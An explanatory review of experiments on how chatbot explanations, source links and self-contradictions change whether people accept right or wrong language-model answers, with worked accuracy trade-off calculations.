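# How explanations, citations and expressions of uncertainty change people's reliance on language-model answers

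## What does it mean to rely too much on a chatbot's answer, and how is it measured?

A chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) usually adds a paragraph of supporting detail to its answer, often some links to web pages, and sometimes a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments that add or remove one of these elements and record what people then do with the answer. Language models still give fluent wrong answers, and people often don't know enough to judge the answers themselves. The extra material might help them notice an error or make the error more convincing.

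### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's answer as one's own, and researchers usually measure it by checking whether the person's answer agrees with the system's. It differs from trust, an attitude that researchers measure by having people rate how credible or dependable a system or its answer is. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, someone in a hurry may follow advice they doubt.

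People's attitudes towards an AI system are only loosely related to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Higher trust ratings for answers with links are therefore weak evidence about what people will do when one of those answers is wrong.

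Whether accepting an answer is a mistake depends on the answer:

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), sixteen people thought aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 instances, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them, so underreliance was rare. It was wrong in 13 instances, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9, so overreliance was common. The sample is far too small to yield general rates.

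The table classifies each decision in hindsight, so it can count a sensible policy as overreliance. Suppose a model is right 19 times in 20 and the user has no means of checking. Accepting every answer is then sensible, yet one acceptance in 20 will count as overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition fails to separate misjudging how often the AI is right from being unable to tell when it is right. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and overreliance as a level above that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They can then divide the lost payoff into a part due to following the AI too often or too seldom and a part due to following it on the wrong occasions. This requires knowing what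 each person would have answered alone, whereas the simpler table, which Kim and colleagues use, requires only an answer key and each person's final answer.

### Explanations and sources

In research on chatbots, an explanation usually means the supporting details that a model gives for its answer. For example, a model asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil may answer no, because Brazil has roughly 213 million people and the continent about 440 million. Those figures support the answer, but they may not be what led the model to produce it. In the older field of explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of models understandable, "explanation" more often meant an account of how the model reached its output.

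A chatbot's explanation can be very different from the process that produced its answer. To obtain explanations for wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a fluent paragraph of support. The same caution applies to a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models produce before the final answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, note that reasoning traces in saved conversations do not reveal the model's internal computation. A user who only wants to know about Brazil may not care about this, since population figures are useful if they make the answer easier to check, whether or not the model used them to produce it.

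Sources are links or references to outside material. Many assistants obtain them through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software turns the question into a search, fetches documents from the web or a database, and adds passages from them to the model's input. The links beside the answer normally point to those documents. A model without retrieval can still write what looks like a reference, but it generates the reference like the rest of its text, so the work or page may not exist. Retrieval reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

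An answer can also appeal to an outside authority without giving a link the reader could check, as in "according to the agency's official notice". In recorded chatbot conversations, Biswas and Lin found wording that invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the responses they analysed, and a written-out web address in 1.33%. Exported conversations may lack links that users saw on screen, so the actual gap could be smaller.

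### The usual experiment

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues has a design typical of the field. Each of 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions while reading responses from a fictional system called "Theta". Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. Within each group of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added links, and one added both.

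The questions were deliberately hard. The researchers wrote 32 from books of surprising facts, gave them to 50 people without assistance, and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Participants therefore had some reason to pay attention to Theta, since easy questions would mostly have measured what they already knew. Every question also had a definite answer, which makes it simple to score whether someone accepted Theta's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how acceptance is much harder to score in open-ended use, where a chatbot may support both options or recommend neither.

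Preparing the responses in advance let the researchers control the wording, whereas in a live conversation the model might make different mistakes for different people. They removed the explanation from a full response to make the bare version, and added three links to make the version with sources. They also assigned the versions to questions at random, so they could attribute a difference in acceptance to the explanation or the links.

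Making half the answers wrong provides enough errors to study. Over eight questions, Theta made four errors per participant, while a model with 95% accuracy would average 0.4. Participants did not learn whether each answer was right, so they could not work out Theta's accuracy as they went along. These controls make the study less like ordinary use, in which people choose their own questions and can ask again.

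Kim and colleagues' main experiment had no group answering without Theta, which limits how well agreement measures reliance. People answered alone only in the pilot, where most got each selected question wrong, so many people who "accepted" a wrong answer from Theta in the main experiment would probably have given it anyway. Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones (78.2% against 67.2%), which the researchers attribute to their choice of questions. Because both conditions use the same questions, the experiment can still show what an explanation adds to a bare answer, but not whether people would have done better without the assistant.

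A no-AI condition measures how accurate people are without assistance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly unaided and 82.6% with a language model, so the assistance helped on balance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two leading candidate answers raised their accuracy well above the unassisted level on items the model got right, but brought no meaningful gain on items it got wrong.

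Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before showing the AI's. This lets them set aside cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this two-step procedure. In the physician study, doctors whose own answer was wrong switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those whose own answer was right resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first guess with this procedure, and that many real decisions involve no such guess.

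### Agreement and accuracy

A rise in agreement can help or harm, depending on which answers people newly accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. At that same rate of agreement, people score 100% if they override only the wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

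Researchers studying classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, encountered this problem before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people working with an AI on two kinds of product review and on law-school admission questions. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, with little net change in accuracy. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's top answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong.

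When an AI is right more often than wrong, people can become more accurate by accepting more of its answers, right and wrong alike, without getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

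For yes/no questions the relation is exact, because rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Let p be the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Then:

**overall accuracy = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong answers)**

When a question has more than two options, the formula overstates accuracy because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

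Now take two displays of the same answers, with invented numbers. Under a plain display, people accept 90% of right answers and reject 30% of wrong ones. A cautious display makes them warier, so that they accept 80% of right answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. It brings a gain of 30 points on wrong answers and a loss of 10 points on right ones. Moving from the plain display to the cautious one changes overall accuracy by:

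(1 − p) × gain − p × loss

The displays are equally good when this change is zero, that is, when (1 − p) × gain = p × loss. Solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

**break-even accuracy = gain on wrong answers ÷ (gain on wrong answers + loss on right answers)**

In the example it is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. The cautious display is better with a model less accurate than that and worse with a more accurate one:

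| Model accuracy | Users' accuracy, plain display | Users' accuracy, cautious display |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 78% |

The cautious display looks like a clear success in an experiment where half the answers are wrong. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten, the same display leaves users six points worse off overall, because its 10-point loss on right answers now applies to 90% of the answers. To avoid a net loss with that assistant, a display must gain at least nine points on wrong answers for every point it loses on right ones. A display that loses nothing on right answers doesn't involve this trade-off.

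If a display lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. When half the answers are wrong, the gain and loss cancel. When the model is right more than half the time, the display lowers overall accuracy. A fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show whether users benefited unless underreliance is measured too. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies used overreliance as a metric and only 8 used underreliance.

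Overall accuracy can also be high when people fail to catch errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without detecting a single error. That is better than either display achieves in the bottom row of the table. To test whether an explanation helps people judge correctness, they therefore propose a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Equal weighting suits that purpose, but a forecast of how well users will do with a particular assistant should weight the answers by how often that assistant is right.

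The break-even calculation assumes that acceptance and rejection rates stay fixed as the model's accuracy changes, but they may well shift. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI agents and under-relied on less skilled ones. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that explanations from the more accurate ones tended to be less useful for judging correctness, mainly on wrong answers. However, the raters in that comparison were language models.

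The calculation also assumes that accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is reasonable for a trivia question. But if acting on a wrong answer about a drug dose does three times the harm of ignoring a right one, each point gained on wrong answers counts three times as much, and the break-even accuracy in the example rises from 75% to 90%.

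## What do an explanation and source links each do to the answers people give?

Kim and colleagues chose the features for their main experiment by watching 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, over video calls in June 2024. Each participant worked through a general factual question, a question on health or law, and a maths problem. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves. Participants then repeated the three tasks with a list of follow-up prompts to try, such as a request for supporting sources or a challenge to the first answer.

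The second round changed people's confidence more than their answers. Participants kept their answer in 44 of the 47 repeated tasks and corrected a wrong one in the other 3. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but this is weak evidence because a model can repeat a mistake.

The researchers identified explanations, contradictions and sources as the main influences on whether people accepted an answer, based on participants' comments. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT provided, the more they could rely on it. Contradictions made people warier. One response said both that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice. Another participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned it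 for three more rounds and arrived at the right answer.

ChatGPT seldom gave sources unless someone asked. They appeared in 17 of the 48 tasks in the first round and in 30 in the second, after people had seen the suggested prompts. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 tasks where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One was a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they found the mistake by checking the sources. But in 4 of the 30 tasks where people checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

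These sessions could not show whether sources or explanations made people do better, because people who check sources may be more careful to begin with. To find out, the researchers had to choose which participants saw sources or explanations.

### The responses in the experiment

Each of the 308 participants in the main experiment saw all eight kinds of response from Theta: right and wrong answers, each with an explanation, links, both or neither (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). The researchers preregistered the study, filing their design and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited the participants, all US adults, online in August 2024. Before starting, participants read that Theta was connected to the internet and that its responses might be inaccurate even when they sounded convincing.

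ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, wrote the explanations, each a single paragraph of at most 180 words. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, because ChatGPT had supplied none for these questions. Perplexity returned five to ten sources for each prompt, and the researchers picked three at random. All the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, although the researchers could not check every statement in them. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to good links and leaves open whether they also trust citations that don't support the answer.

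For example, in the wrong version of the answer about Brazil's share of South America's population, Theta said that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil. The explanation put Brazil's population at over 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, so anyone who did the division could see that the answer was wrong. The three links under it led to population pages for Brazil and South America. Participants who saw the links without the explanation got a one-sentence answer and had to open a page to find any figures.

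The first two rows of the table show the shares of answers that people accepted under each display. When Theta was right, people who accepted its answer were also right, so the first row also shows people's accuracy on the questions Theta got right. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Bare answer | Explanation only | Links only | Explanation and links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
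| **Right answers accepted** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| **Wrong answers accepted** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| **People's accuracy when Theta was wrong** | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| **People's overall accuracy, half of Theta's answers right** | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

### Explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers

Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance by 11 points when the answer was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Overreliance increased, but overall accuracy also rose from 44.5% to 47.7% because people gained more on the right answers than they lost on the wrong ones.

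The evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is weak, even though agreement rose more on right answers. Kim and colleagues used a regression model that allowed for some people being more agreeable and some questions being harder. In that model, explanations significantly raised agreement, but the researchers report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Agreement also had more room to rise on right answers, since people had rejected 32.8% of the bare right answers and only 21.8% of the bare wrong ones.

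When links were already present, the pattern reversed. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 8.7, so overall accuracy fell from 52.6% to 51.5%. In a later talk, the first author combined the displays with and without links. Across both, Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised people's accuracy from 70.3% to 79.1% when Theta was right and lowered it from 26.8% to 20.1% when Theta was wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, the net gain was about one percentage point.

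Participants' comments help explain why acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. In a final questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. The lack of an explanation is a reason to doubt an answer whether it is right or wrong, and any fluent paragraph removes that reason. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar result. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice that people overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

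### Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones

Adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance by 6.2 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10 points when it was wrong. This difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = .002). The evidence that links increase acceptance of right answers is weaker, because the researchers do not report the 6.2-point rise as significant by itself.

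Links had a smaller effect when the answer came with an explanation, raising acceptance of right answers by 1.7 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 5.9. This may be because people who find the explanation convincing see less need to check the sources. However, the three-way interaction was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that explanations weaken the effect of links.

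In the final questionnaire, 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. One wrote, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer." Another 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no links. Only the first habit can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it depends on what the sources contain, whereas someone who rejects every answer without links will reject right answers too.

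Researchers have seen the same two-way shift in data analysis. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports experiments with citations showing the analytic steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. Participants judged correct claims more accurate and incorrect claims less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. Judging a claim's accuracy is not the same as adopting it as an answer, but the citations again gave participants something they could check.

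### Most people never opened a link

Each participant saw links on four of the eight questions. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 45 opened at least one on all four questions, and the other 74 did so on one, two or three. People were no more likely to check when Theta was wrong. When an answer had links but no explanation, they opened at least one link for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. They opened links slightly less often when the answer also had an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .086).

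Those who did open a link gave more accurate answers. The last column gives people's accuracy on the responses that had no links.

| | Opened a link | Had links, opened none | Had no links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **People's accuracy when Theta was right** | 81.7% | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| **People's accuracy when Theta was wrong** | 37.0% | 24.2% | 19.5% |

Kim and colleagues assigned links to questions at random, but people chose whether to open them. The gap between the first two columns therefore reflects both the effect of reading a source and differences between the people who read them and those who didn't. People who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes versus 1.08), and some of them may have done better than average even without sources. They also rated the response's justification lower. They may have opened a link because the response seemed weak, or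 thought less of the response after reading the page.

Even people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. One reason may be that the researchers got the links by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, so its search could favour pages that seemed to fit that answer. For example, one wrong response stated that more people had been to the Moon than to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Two of its links led to pages about moonwalkers and the third to a page on what explorers have found in the trench. The correct response linked to a list of people who had been to the bottom. All these pages were relevant, but a reader with the first set had to work harder to find the mistake.

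People who had links and opened none still caught somewhat more errors than people without links (24.2% against 19.5%). Participants could see the full web addresses, and some of these contradicted a wrong answer. For example, one address included the words "over 2 million working parts" below an answer that wrongly said the eye has fewer than a million moving parts. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often people noticed such clues. Some participants may also have opened no links because they had already decided that Theta was wrong.

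How often people open sources varies with the setting. In the think-aloud sessions, where a researcher was on the call, participants checked sources in 63.8% of the tasks that offered them, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people saw a claim, an AI system's verdict, the system's stated certainty and, for some participants, an explanation. They could also open two passages of evidence or choose to do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that, in the same experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Fact-checking normally involves looking at evidence, whereas someone answering trivia questions for a small payment can finish without it.

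### Contradictions in the explanation

The researchers had not planned to put contradictions into Theta's responses, but they found them in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers. The Brazil response was one of the three. Another stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third stated that every mammal except the platypus bears live young, then named the echidna as another mammal that lays eggs.

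People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions apparently alerted some people to the error. But people still accepted most of these answers, even though the explanations contained the facts that refuted them and the researchers had judged the contradictions easy for most people to notice.

This comparison is based on only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways. For example, two of them came with numbers that a reader could compare at a glance. The materials also don't show how a contradiction affects whether people accept a right answer.

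In August 2025, some of the same researchers addressed part of this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They gave 604 people the same set of questions, with an explanation in every response and no links. This time they deliberately made half the explanations contradictory, for right and wrong answers alike. People agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the contradictory ones, so the effect of contradictions does not depend on three unusual questions.

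Those percentages combine right and wrong answers, and the statistical model used a single effect of contradiction for both. If people reject right answers just as readily when the explanation contradicts itself, a contradiction is a useful warning only where it mostly accompanies wrong answers. Contradictions did mostly accompany wrong answers in the original 24 explanations, but that is a small sample from one language model. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for users. The effect on accuracy would depend on how often the software flagged right answers.

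Chen and colleagues also tested whether watching a short video first could make people more careful. Three groups each watched a different version, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched nothing. The videos made no significant difference to overall agreement, which was between 74% and 77% in every group. But people who watched the machine video accepted only 57.1% of the contradictory responses, while still accepting 87.3% of the consistent ones.

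### What people thought of the responses

After each question in the main experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Theta's response justified its answer well and whether it contained information that helped them decide on their own answer. The researchers call the second measure actionability. Participants could also write a follow-up question or tick a box to say they were satisfied, but Theta never replied.

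| | Bare answer | Explanation only | Links only | Explanation and links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Justification, right answers** | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| **Justification, wrong answers** | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| **Actionability, right answers** | 2.56 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 6.13 |
| **Actionability, wrong answers** | 2.91 | 5.32 | 4.59 | 5.62 |
| **Wrote a follow-up question, right answers** | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
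| **Wrote a follow-up question, wrong answers** | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

When answers came with an explanation but no links, people rated the justification almost the same for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51). With links, they rated it about half a point higher for right answers. Explanations without links also made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.47 out of 7, against 4.92 for a wrong answer with neither an explanation nor links).

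The fall in follow-up questions suggests that people were more satisfied, but it could also leave errors undiscovered. People who had accepted a wrong answer, and so had the most to gain from another question, wrote a follow-up in 33.4% of cases, compared with 67.5% for people who had rejected one. It's unclear how much more follow-ups would have helped them, because few follow-up questions challenged the answer. In a sample of 200, the researchers classed 61% as requests for related information, 28.5% as requests for sources or explanations, and 14.5% as expressions of doubt or disagreement. The follow-up prompts in the think-aloud sessions had also seldom changed anyone's answer.

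Kim and colleagues see a tension between what people like and what helps them avoid errors. Participants preferred responses with explanations. They rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 when the answer came with only an explanation and 3.90 when it came with only links, but the wrong answers with explanations misled them more often (82.8% of the time, compared with 68.2%). Developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, which could therefore increase overreliance.

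### Which display leaves people most accurate?

People's answers were most accurate overall with links alone in the experiment, where half the model's answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues caution that links with an explanation could do better when the model is much more accurate than its users. When the model was wrong, people's accuracy was 8.7 points higher with links alone than with both (31.8% against 23.1%), but when it was right, their accuracy was 6.5 points lower (73.4% against 79.9%). At these rates, adding an explanation to the links would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, which is 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 6.5). This threshold is calculated from the paper's table, and the researchers did not test models of different accuracy.

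The 57% figure is also imprecise. Each percentage in the calculation comes from 308 answers. If we treat those answers as independent, the figure has a standard error of roughly 16 points, so the true break-even could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 89%.

Applying the measured acceptance rates to models of different accuracy gives the following estimates of how often users would end up with the right answer:

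| Model accuracy | Bare answer | Explanation only | Links only | Explanation and links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 75% | 55.9% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

In these figures, adding links to an explained answer raised people's accuracy both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so showing both leads to higher accuracy than an explanation alone, however accurate the model is. People also took longer with the links, by about 13 seconds on a right answer and 23 seconds on a wrong one. Removing the explanation involves a trade-off between accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones. With a model that is right nine times in ten, it would leave users five points less accurate.

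Even with the best display in the bottom row, users score well below the 90% they would get by accepting every answer. Rejecting right answers accounts for about 18 points of their errors, and accepting wrong ones for about 8. The shortfall is partly due to the difficulty of the questions, since a right answer from Theta often contradicted what the participant already believed. The lack of feedback also contributes, because people who knew that an assistant was right 90% of the time would probably accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

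## When does a one-sided explanation help people catch errors, and when does it mislead them?

A one-sided explanation argues only for the answer the model has given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In other experiments, explanations for false labels on news headlines made the labels more convincing, while explanations on law-school admission questions helped students use right answers and correct some of the wrong ones. The difference seems to depend largely on whether readers could use the explanation to check the answer.

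### Longer explanations made people more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading its explanations. They measured the model's confidence using probabilities that users don't normally see. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so researchers can read off the probability it gives each option in a multiple-choice question. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

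In the study, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

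The study measured two gaps between people and models. One is the calibration gap, which concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and only 60% are right, their calibration error for that group is 30 points. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

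The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' internal confidence and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each is scored by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence scored about 0.59 to 0.60. That internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that the models' explanations did not convey.

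Everyone in that first experiment saw a full explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the overconfidence. A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, compared long explanations, short explanations, and no explanation, only the answer and a phrase about the model's certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident with short explanations than with none, and most confident with long ones. But their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. Both scores may be low because the researchers varied the phrase about certainty regardless of whether the answer was right, which added noise to people's confidence.

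People who saw the exam questions also chose an answer themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and ended up about as accurate as it was (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording about certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to find better ones.

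### Explanations made false labels more convincing

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that support false conclusions. For each of 28 news headlines, they had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", producing one explanation for the correct label and one for the incorrect label. They call the explanations for the incorrect label deceptive, although the model was only completing the sentence they had started.

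The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's label of "true" or "false", which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. One group saw only the label, and the other also saw an explanation. Comparing the groups separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the label.

Wrong labels had a large effect even without an explanation. In the researchers' regression model, they raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points on the five-point scale and lowered belief in true headlines by an estimated 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Correct labels moved beliefs towards the truth, with or without an explanation.

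In a comparison they had not preregistered, Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

Some deceptive explanations had a flaw that readers could notice without looking anything up. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The supporting explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't show that the headline was true even if the tour were real. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid when its truth would not establish the headline's label. People believed false headlines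 less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (a difference of 0.35, p = .02), but validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline tended to believe it slightly more than others did when it came with a deceptive explanation. Because knowledge was self-rated, this correlation may reflect overconfidence, and it doesn't show that expertise makes people easier to mislead.

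An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), describes a second set of participants who judged trivia statements. Its table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the results above, which come only from the headlines, but it shows how easily people can misjudge a plausible explanation even when they are checking it.

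### Explanations helped students with logic questions

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw its answers in one of four displays, with 20 students per display, and earned money for every correct answer.

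In the table, a wrong answer counts as corrected only if the student rejected it and then chose the right option.

| | AI's answer only | With AI-written explanation | With expert-written explanation | With AI's stated probabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Right answers accepted** | 62.5% | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.0% |
| **Wrong answers corrected** | 27.5% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% |
| **People's overall accuracy** | 48.5% | 72.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% |

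With the AI-written explanations, students accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. At these rates, the explanations would raise users' accuracy however often the model was right. Students who saw them also did better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every answer, but they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

The advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant against each of the other displays. The evidence on error correction is weaker because it comes from only four wrong answers and 20 students per group. Students corrected the wrong answer in 38 of 80 responses with the explanations and 22 of 80 without. Cohen and colleagues report an overall difference between the groups on this measure but no comparison between these two displays. They give the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, which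 may be a copying mistake. The study had no group without AI assistance.

These explanations were also less one-sided than those in the other experiments. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, explaining what it meant and how it related to the question. A student who doubted the model's choice could therefore read about the alternatives. The result may not hold for explanations that support only the chosen answer.

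The same researchers tested explanations on visual puzzles, each showing a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

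A second experiment split 100 students into five groups and gave each student ten puzzles. Students without an AI scored 24.6%. Those with one scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the ways of displaying its output. Students who read AI-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate for any display, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probabilities. That gap could be due to chance, and the researchers selected puzzles separately for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

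It isn't clear why explanations helped on one task and not on the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers may find it hard to translate a verbal explanation into shapes and positions. But the explanations for the puzzles also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers asked it to explain only the option it picked as best. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences.

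### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Checking the answer also has to be easier than solving the problem, since otherwise people might as well solve it themselves.

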